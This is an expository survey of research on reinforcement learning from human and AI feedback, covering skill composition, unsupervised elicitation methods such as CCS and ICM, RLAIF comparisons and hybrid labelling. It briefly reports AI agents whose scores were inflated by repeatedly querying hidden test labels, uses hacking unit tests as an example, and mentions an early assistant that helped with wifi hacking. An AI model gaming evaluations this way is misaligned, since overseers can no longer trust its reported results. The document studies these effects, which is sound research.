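The starting point also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began from a pretraining checkpoint. When the model had first trained on written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. This suggests that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but 32 tries may be too few to tell. In Yue and colleagues' tests, base models sometimes needed hundreds of tries to catch up with the models trained by reinforcement learning.

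### Many small selections

The two sides disagree partly about whether training selects whole solutions or individual steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will write the whole solution about once in a million tries, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is about 0.02%. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the problem about 36% of the time.

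The base model already got each of those steps right half the time, so you could say that training only selected among things the model already did, but nobody would ever have seen it write the full solution. Training can't begin with the 20-step problem, because the model would almost never solve it. It can begin with five-step problems, which the model solves one time in 32, and then move to longer ones.

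Whether skills combine like this depends on the training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69% right, compared with 40% after the same kind of training on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had practised with and find solutions with structures they hadn't seen. They learned solutions that split the work evenly before those that needed one long chain of steps, and they remained unreliable at producing some of the lopsided solutions.

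*OMEGA* (2025) is less encouraging. Its models were trained on separate mathematical skills and often scored above 69% on each, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Training brought no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. Sun and colleagues also found that their trained models did much better on harder or recombined problems than on ones that needed an unfamiliar approach. Together with *Composition-RL*, these results suggest that models need training on problems that combine skills, and that training on two-step problems can be enough to improve results on three-step ones.

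Comparing how many tries a model needs before and after training is more useful than asking whether an ability was "already in the model". Language models have now proved theorems that were open problems for mathematicians, so the phrase can't mean "already written in the training text". It could mean that the model knew every step and would have found the right sequence with enough search, but in that sense AlphaZero's best moves were already in the rules of chess. For the Manufactoria puzzles, the number of tries fell from thousands, if the model could solve them at all, to about one.

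Such long chains of selection are harder to sustain with human feedback. A proof checker is as reliable on the thousandth round of training as on the first, however strange the model's proofs have become, but a reward model's scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from the kinds of answers that people compared. To keep going, developers would also need judgments of the new answers from people who can tell which ones are better.

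## Can a model reproduce human judgments without any human labels?

If human labels mostly point to concepts that a model already has, the model might be able to label the examples itself and then train on those labels. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation because the model gets no labels from anyone else. It differs from having an AI assistant label the examples, since the assistant has already learned from human feedback.

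On several standard tests, a model can reproduce human judgments without any human labels about as well as it can after training on a few thousand correct ones. This fails when what people want isn't the most prominent pattern in the model.

### Searching for truth inside a model

An early version is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Take the question "Are cats mammals?" Adding "Yes" makes one statement and adding "No" makes another, and exactly one of the two is true. The model reads both, and the researchers record its internal activity at the end of each. They then train a probe, a small classifier that turns this activity into a probability that the statement is true. The training uses no correct answers. It only minimizes the average over many questions of

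$$\big[p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\big]^2 + \min\{p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}}\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving 50% to everything.

Over ten datasets, the CCS probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the same models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap. It also stayed accurate when prompts were misleading. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the probe stayed above 82%.

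But the formula gives the same score to a probe and to the same probe with its answers reversed. Burns and colleagues tried both versions on each test set and reported the better result, so the test labels supplied one bit of information per set.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) found a more serious problem. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h makes both terms zero, which is the best possible score. An arbitrary property therefore fits the formula as well as truth does, and what the probe learns depends on what is most prominent in the model's internal activity.

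To test this, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes sorted the bananas from the sheds perfectly. When the prompts instead included a remark that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, the probes followed Alice. (They may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, as the researchers point out.)

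Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and superstitions helps a model predict text from the internet, and a set of false beliefs can be just as consistent as a set of true ones. The model may well represent truth too, but nothing in the formula identifies truth as the concept people want.

### Pointing with bad labels

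Poor labels might be enough to point to the right concept. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by fine-tuning the GPT-4 base model on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5.

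That was the typical result on 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or applying common sense. It rose to nearly 0.8 when the training also encouraged the student to favor its own confident predictions over the teacher's labels. The student evidently had the right concepts already, and training on labels full of mistakes could still get it to use them.

The exception was predicting which ChatGPT answer people had preferred, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. One explanation is that sentiment is a more salient concept than what these raters liked, meaning the model more readily uses it to organise examples. Burns and colleagues also warn that pretraining text already contains human judgments on tasks like theirs, so these abilities may be easier to bring out than those of a future model that outperforms people.

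### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) removes the weak teacher as well. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which a base model can predict each one from the others.

Suppose a dataset *D* consists of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, each "True" or "False". The program hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms. The total is high if all the labels follow one concept that the model recognises. Labelling everything "True" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the program subtracts a count of logical contradictions, I(D). The full score is

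$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

where α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

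Hacking unit tests means getting a program to pass its automatic checks by cheating. The four statements can be labelled true or false in 16 ways. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. If exactly one in each pair is true, only four labellings remain. Two of them are mixed, meaning that the statements labelled true either support both honesty and hacking the tests or oppose both. Suppose the model gives each label in a mixed set a 30% chance after seeing the other three, and each label in the set False, True, False, True a 90% chance. With α at 50, the mixed set scores −241 and the other set scores −21.

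The set True, False, True, False is just as consistent, and would be correct if "harmless" meant "harmful". It scores lower because the model learned what the word means in pretraining. The word in the prompt therefore determines which of the two opposite sets scores higher, whereas CCS needed test labels to choose between them.

There are far too many possible labellings to score them all, so the program searches step by step:

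1. It picks a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another example and gives it whichever label the model finds most likely in light of the current ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. If U has gone up, it keeps the change. If U has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise undoes it.
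5. It lowers T slightly and returns to step 2, sometimes revisiting examples it has already labelled.

This is a form of simulated annealing, in which accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 5 is accepted 61% of the time at the first step, but only about 2% of the time at the thousandth.

The random labels help convey the task to the model, because the prompt alone barely does. They don't have to be correct, since the program can revise them later. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, starting from labels that were all wrong lowered the final accuracy only moderately. When the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the resulting labels.

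### How close it comes

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models using three tasks. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the model judged whether a given solution or answer was correct. For Alpaca, it judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Correct answers | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
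| Crowd workers | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| CCS probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

Alpaca is the most relevant dataset here because it is about preferences. The correct answers in its test set were majority votes of four people, while each crowd label used for training came from one person. ICM's 2.5-point lead is about 23 of the 933 test comparisons, so it could be partly due to chance. But even a tie would mean that about 2,000 human preference labels were no better than labels the model could generate itself.

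The model learned more from ICM's labels than from correct labels with enough flipped at random to match ICM's accuracy, so accuracy doesn't fully explain how useful ICM's labels were. ICM's mistakes presumably fit what the model had already learned about the task, so they interfere less with its training.

People can also be worse judges than the model. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five annotators correctly identified which was the man's 60% of the time. A model trained with ICM did so 79.7% of the time, and one trained on the bloggers' self-reported gender did so 80.5% of the time.

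In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM produced its results and found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. Putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between asking the base model directly and giving it many correctly labeled examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of prompts with correct labels. Since a random label contains no information about anyone's preferences, the benefit must have come from showing the model what the task looked like.

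Bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples with contradictions removed, closed 83–100% of the gap. The general finding is therefore better supported than ICM's exact numbers, which Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce. On Alpaca, they found that label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples, and a user without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

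The tie with human labels also depends on the amount of data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, models trained on the datasets' own labels improved by about 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or got worse. The study did not test ICM at that size. Shrivastava and colleagues think the model probably learns something new in the larger training runs. For Alpaca, that could include its raters' preferences, which tens of thousands of labels may show much better than two thousand.

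### An assistant without preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train a general assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They collected 5,000 pairs of outputs and gave the model one description of the task: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The model labelled the pairs, and the researchers used its labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way with labels from the people who supply Anthropic's production data.

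The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

However, another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistants, and no people compared them. If similar pretraining gives Claude models similar preferences, the Opus reward model may give high scores to the same responses as the self-labelled reward model. It was also a production system, presumably trained with human feedback. The result is therefore good evidence that ICM can replace one set of human labels, but weaker evidence that users would like the two assistants equally.

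ICM did less well when the reward models themselves were tested. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with agreed answers, ICM's reward model was right 79% of the time on average, and the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better. On the two hardest parts, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels got 66%. The human labels apparently contained information about hard comparisons that the model didn't produce on its own.

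With only 512 human labels, the advantage reversed, and ICM was ahead by 6%. ICM was also slightly ahead of 5,000 human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. The stronger model therefore benefited more from human labels, though you might expect it to need them less. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to win once models are far better than people at the tasks.

### Poems about the sun

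To show where the method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a preference. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B which poem was better, without telling it the rule. With ICM, the model did no better than random guessing.

The model can detect the word "sun", and it has learned something about what makes a poem good. But neither its pretraining nor the prompt contains the fact that these particular people like poems about the sun. The limit on what N labels can add applies here with N = 0, so a longer search wouldn't help.

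Labelling every sun poem as better would score well on U, because the labels would be consistent and, after a few examples, easy to predict. Labelling every sun poem as worse, or always preferring the poem that rhymes, would also score well. Any rule that the model can recognise gets a high score, so U can't be used to identify the rule that a person prefers.

With feedback, a few dozen comparisons would probably be enough to pick out "sun" from a thousand possible favourite words. The instruction "prefer poems about the sun" would identify it without any comparisons.

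This is the boundary between eliciting a concept and learning a preference. Millions of writers share a meaning of "harmless", so a model can largely infer from the word alone which labels people want. A private preference has no such shared meaning, so the person who holds it has to reveal it. Because the researchers designed the poem task to be impossible, it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this. Personal preferences are an obvious case, but a model can also go wrong on a question with an objective answer.

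### When something else stands out more

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests are too easy for these methods because correctness is the most salient difference between examples, about half the examples are correct, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these features. They tested CCS, several other probes, and bootstrapped prompting, which they used in place of ICM because ICM is slow.

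In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and altering its tense changed it by less than 2. The loss apparently depends on how much the distraction stands out to the model.

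Even when the prompt clearly asked about the right concept, the labels often matched a different concept about as well or better. In a dataset of political statements rated by fact-checkers, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except probes that combined many directions in the model's internal activity produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In a dataset of comments on news sites, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched whether the comment was toxic about as well as whether it was sexually explicit, or better.

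This is a harder case than the poems, because the prompt did contain the missing information. The model was told to judge facts but sorted by politics instead. A description therefore selects a concept reliably only if the examples contain no stronger competing pattern.

Unbalanced data caused further problems. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of them safe and others designed to download and run malicious software. They measured the chance that a method would score a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them got above 0.75. Yet a probe trained on a labelled set of simple number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. In that case, correct labels for an easy and unrelated task were worth more than unlabelled examples of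 the real one. (With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach got only 0.67.)

The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that can't be right or wrong. A good method would score the mathematics confidently and give the political opinions scores near the middle. The researchers used a measure that equals 50% when a method's scores are spread the same way for both, and approaches 100% when the political scores are all in the middle. Every method that didn't use correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

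No one had asked for a liberal model or supplied any political labels. The liberal lean came from the pretrained model, and repeated rounds of self-labelling made it firm. Unsupervised training can therefore give a model values that no one chose, which is a separate problem from failing to learn the intended values.

### What people still supplied

A method without labels can still depend on a lot of human judgment. Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes this point about computer vision, where many systems learn from unlabelled photographs. Web photos of tigers mostly show the animal in the centre of the frame, and photos of cups tend to show the handle on the right. Photographers chose these compositions, and a model trained on the photos learns from those choices.

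In ICM, people wrote the task description. The one for the Claude assistant has eleven words, or about 110 bits at a generous ten bits per word, while 5,000 preference labels could hold up to 5,000 bits. But the description served much of the same purpose as the labels because the model already knew what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" usually mean. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their research, that people still need to write a description or constitution (a list of principles for the model to follow), because the method gives them only limited control over how the model behaves.

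People also chose which questions to ask and which answers to compare, and this affects which differences stand out. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets for CCS so that half of the answers were correct, which requires knowing which answers are correct. Shrivastava and colleagues chose equal numbers of "True" and "False" predictions for their bootstrapped prompts. That makes sense only if the data is roughly balanced, which a company looking for rare malicious commands couldn't assume.

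The consistency rule is another human contribution. Without it, ICM nearly always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label. The rule that A and B can't each be better than the other is simple logic, so applying it requires no answer key. For TruthfulQA, however, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule was derived from the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

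One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all marked wrong. The rule forces these four to share a label, so a model that knows London is the British capital also labels Saint Petersburg correctly, regardless of what it knows about Russia. The rule probably raised ICM's score of 90.9% somewhat, though Wen and colleagues found that removing it made results on this test only moderately worse.

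Finally, people supplied the test labels, which can influence a method even if it never trains on them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the problem of training a strong model with a weak teacher. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude-based agents recovered 97% within five days, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and every score revealed a little about the hidden human labels. Some of the agents' gains came from real ideas, which also worked on mathematics problems. One of the best ideas, tried on production data with Claude Sonnet 4, improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

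Researchers also relied on test labels to find the failures with sun poems and political statements. On a task that people can't judge, they would have no such labels and couldn't tell a method that had learned to sort by politics from one that had learned to sort by truth. Wen and colleagues therefore say that people would still have to check whether a model trained this way interprets its constitution as intended.

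## When can AI feedback replace human feedback?

An easier way to avoid collecting human labels is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an existing AI assistant picks the better of two answers. The reward model learns from these choices, and everything else works as in RLHF.

On common tasks such as summarizing a forum post, people like the outputs of models trained on AI feedback about as much as those of models trained on human feedback. But the model giving the feedback has usually been trained on human feedback already, so its labels may just pass on that earlier feedback.

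### Principles in place of labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI feedback to make a chatbot harmless. They started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful to everyone, including people with bad intentions. For example, it recommended an app to a user who asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

In the first stage of training, the assistant criticized its own answer according to a written principle, then rewrote it. The rewritten wifi answer called the hack an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated this four times per prompt, picking a principle at random each time, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

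In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, is given both answers as a multiple-choice question, with a principle for choosing between them. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model gives to A and B become the label, so a 70% preference for A counts for less than a 95% one. The labels are then used to train a reward model as usual.

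The feedback model labelled 182,831 comparisons about harm using 16 principles and no human labels. The principle about the wise person is 23 words long. If the others are about as long, the whole list contains fewer than 4,000 bits, at a generous ten bits per word. Bai and colleagues say in a footnote that such a small number of bits deserves careful study.

As with ICM's task description, so few bits can replace so many labels because the feedback model has already learned what words like "ethical" and "polite" mean.

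Crowd workers found the model trained on AI feedback more harmless than one trained on human labels about harm. But the comparison put the human labels at a disadvantage, because they had been collected under different instructions from those used in the final test. The workers who supplied the labels had picked the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that". By the final test, the researchers wanted a model that explained its objections, so they told the crowd workers to prefer answers that did this when both were equally harmless.

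I would be wrong to read this as proof that AI judges harm better than people do.

The result is better evidence that written principles are easier to update than human labels. When the model started answering hostile questions by telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and its behaviour seemed to improve. If they had used human labels, they would have had to collect new ones.

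Other parts of the system also used human feedback. The reward model and the assistant that rewrote the harmful answers both learned helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons. In one version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. The researchers used the RLHF-trained assistant for this because it reasoned better than a pretrained model, so its labels could reflect what it had learned from human feedback.

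### The same task with both kinds of label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made the first direct comparison. They took existing sets of human comparisons, had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs, and trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small on each set of labels. Because models often favour whichever answer comes first, the labeler saw each pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the results. Human raters then compared the trained models with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning:

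| Human raters' verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summaries to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred its helpful replies to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Rated its replies harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Raters preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI labels to those of the model trained on human labels 50% of the time, and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Both models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. After a correction for length, their win rates over the baseline fell but remained close, at 59% and 61%. An AI label cost an estimated $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

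The researchers also tested how well each reward model predicted human choices that it hadn't trained on. For helpful replies, the model trained on human labels was right 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. For summaries, the figures were 79.3% and 74.2%. So the human labels contained information about these people's choices that the AI labels lacked, but it didn't make the final model more popular.

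Perhaps that information was mostly about the habits of particular annotators, which the new raters didn't share. The harmlessness result fits this explanation. The reward model trained on AI labels was slightly worse at predicting the original annotators' choices, but training with it produced a model whose replies the new raters called harmless 12 percentage points more often.

It is also possible that a reward model's accuracy is not a good guide to how good the resulting policy is. Lee and colleagues tried two prompts for the labeler, and one led to a less accurate reward model but better summaries, which raters preferred 59% of the time.

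Mixing human and AI labels didn't help. A summarizer trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers tried only one way of mixing the labels and suggest others, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved model's answers.

### A labeler no stronger than the policy

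PaLM 2 Large is much bigger than the model it was teaching, so some of the improvement could have come from its greater knowledge. To test this, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeler too. Its labels matched human choices on summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large model. If either summary was equally likely to be chosen beforehand, each label from the small model gave about 0.05 bits of information about the person's choice, compared with 0.24 for the large model.

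Still, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. After the length correction, the rate was 59% for both the small labeler and the large one. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels can average out many mistakes, as long as they aren't all in the same direction.

In another version, the labeler scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, the labeler was an exact copy of the starting policy, and raters preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 66% of the time. The copy had no information about people that the policy lacked, so the only new information in its scores came from the rating instructions, which makes this a very clear case of selection. People did help choose which saved version of the model to use, partly by reading a dozen examples.

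This doesn't show that pretraining alone was enough, however, because all of these labelers had been through instruction tuning, which is training on demonstrations. They had no reinforcement learning, but the demonstrations may have taught them something about what people count as a good answer. The label-free method ICM is a better test of pretraining because it starts from a base model, and it also roughly matched human labels on Alpaca.

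Adding two worked comparisons to the AI labeler's prompt slightly lowered its agreement with people on summaries and helpfulness, but raised it on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%. The examples apparently added little to the labeler's existing ability to judge summaries, but they helped it match this dataset's standard for harm.

### Feedback as a way of copying a stronger model

Much of the apparent success of AI feedback comes from using a stronger model to give the feedback than to write the answers used for training. In the open-source recipes of 2023, a model typically imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, confirmed that the second step could raise a model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But when they skipped that step and had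 the models imitate GPT-4's answers instead, the results were as good or better for every base model they tried.

When models were first trained to imitate GPT-4's answers, further training on GPT-4's preferences added little or nothing. The same happened when Claude supplied both the answers and the preferences. So where AI feedback had helped, it had mainly been making up for the weaker answers that the models imitated first.

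The test should have favoured the models trained on preferences, because the same AI model supplied the preferences and judged the results, using the same prompt. But no people judged the results, so the test is better evidence about how to copy GPT-4 than about whether human judgments are redundant. GPT-4 had also learned from human feedback, so a model that copies its answers gets some of that feedback indirectly.

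Sharma and colleagues use a toy problem with 100 possible answers to illustrate why training a student model to copy a teacher's answers can work better than training it on the teacher's feedback. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. If the teacher only compares the student's answers, its feedback can rarely reward an answer as good as its own, because the student rarely produces one.

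The base model mattered too. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it learned from comparisons of its own model family's answers, and 68.5% with comparisons of Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B got less than 48% with either set, so better answers to learn from didn't make up for a weaker base model.

The researchers warn against applying their main result to human feedback. An AI model can write a good answer about as easily as it can compare two, but people often prefer answers that they wouldn't have had the time or knowledge to write. Lee and colleagues' self-scoring experiment also shows that AI feedback can help without a stronger model to copy.

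### How much judgment does a label need?

Some useful preference labels are made without judging the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) started from the recipe for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. That recipe collects answers to 271,000 prompts from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judges them at a cost of about $10,000.

They replaced all of this with two small models. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote one answer to each prompt, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the other, and the label always favoured the larger model's answer. Neither a person nor an AI judge read them. The results, averaged over 11 benchmarks, were:

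| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Small models, larger one always preferred | 63.4 |
| The same answers, with GPT-4o choosing | 62.9 |

The 3-billion-parameter model scores only 57.5 by itself, so the trained model scored well above both models that generated its training data. GPT-4o's choices matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and having it judge every pair did not improve results overall.

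A simpler experiment shows how two weak answers can improve a stronger model. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. When the researchers trained it to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Preference training pushes a model in the direction that separates the better answer from the worse one, and can push it well beyond the better answer.

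Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Picture each classifier as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and let α be the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the perfect classifier's. Its error rate is then

$$\text{error} = \frac{\arccos(\alpha)}{\pi}$$

Training a student to prefer a better teacher's labels over a worse teacher's initially moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' arrows, with both arrows scaled to the same length. This difference has a component of α_better − α_worse towards the perfect classifier, which is positive however bad both teachers are.

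Suppose the teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, so they are right 60% and 53% of the time, and the student has a cosine of 0.5, so it is right 67% of the time. The difference between the teachers still has a component of 0.2 in the right direction. The rest consists of the teachers' mistakes, which are mostly unrelated to the student's own if there are enough dimensions. The student therefore improves if training stops before it learns too many of the teachers' mistakes.

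Each label can therefore contain almost no judgment. The rule "prefer the bigger model" takes a few bits to state, and it generated hundreds of thousands of labels. But the rule works only because of what is in the answers. Both Qwen models had been post-trained, presumably towards much the same behaviour, so the larger model tends to get closer to it. The 8-billion-parameter student had also already trained on answers written by people and by GPT-4o.

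Even on these benchmarks, preferring the larger model's answers doesn't always help. Training a student model to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the student worse. The researchers suspect that training lowered the probability of both answers in each pair, even though both were much better than anything the student would write.

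None of the benchmarks used human raters, and most consist of questions with right answers. The size rule would be useless for learning that somebody likes poems about the sun, because a bigger model is no more likely than a smaller one to mention the sun.

### Where human labels still helped

If AI labels are mostly right, the obvious plan is to use human labels only where the AI is wrong. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues collected both human and AI labels for 10,000 comparisons. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two, and used it to decide which comparisons people should label. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns.

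Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the AI's mistakes without having both labels for every pair. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was given.
3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the program flips the label. People label some of the other doubtful pairs.
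4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times each, together with the pairs on which the old one agreed most strongly.

Human labels for a selected 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on chat dialogues from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs barely helped, and five rounds of the procedure without human labels improved accuracy by less than one point.

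These strong results were measured against human labels that a model had partly changed. Xu and colleagues used existing datasets, which were noisy. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the dialogues and 20% of the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout the study. Labels are easier for a reward model to learn after another reward model has cleaned them up, so the 89.6% is probably inflated.

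Tidying the human labels, by pooling them and removing the ones that didn't fit, made them clearly better. The researchers trained policies on different labels for the dialogues and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results with a baseline. The win rate was 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels, 51.0% with the original human labels, and 55.7% with the tidied human labels. The original human labels were hardly better than the AI's, which fits the tie Lee and colleagues found on dialogues from the same collection. So human labels can tie with AI labels because they are noisy, even when they contain information that the AI labels don't.

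### Human examples that steer AI labels

People can also show an AI labeler how to judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 40 million comparisons this way and trained their main reward models on the best 26 million.

Annotators carefully label a small set of pairs. The researchers train a reward model on AI labels and test it on the human ones. Wherever the reward model makes a mistake or has low confidence, the program searches for similar unlabelled pairs, up to eight for each mistake. A group of AI models labels these new pairs. The prompt for each pair includes the most similar human-labelled examples, so one person's decision can influence many AI labels. After eight rounds, the process continues on millions of pairs with no further human work.

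The researchers tested the parts of this process separately in the first round. Having AI models check the extra data on their own raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, while having people check it raised the score by 2.3 points. When the AI models were given similar human-labelled examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with AI labelling alone.

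That looks like a clear win for human judgment, but a second test complicates it:

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 3.2 |

People who only read the two answers and picked one did little better than the AI models. Most of the gain came when people could look up facts and have code tested. The study didn't include an AI judge with the same tools, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from human judgment and how much came from checking. The AI judges date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models might do much better.

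### What developers still asked people for in 2026

Recent projects divide the work of giving feedback between people and AI models. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preference labels and written rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where a program can't check the answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer, much like a constitution for a particular kind of task.

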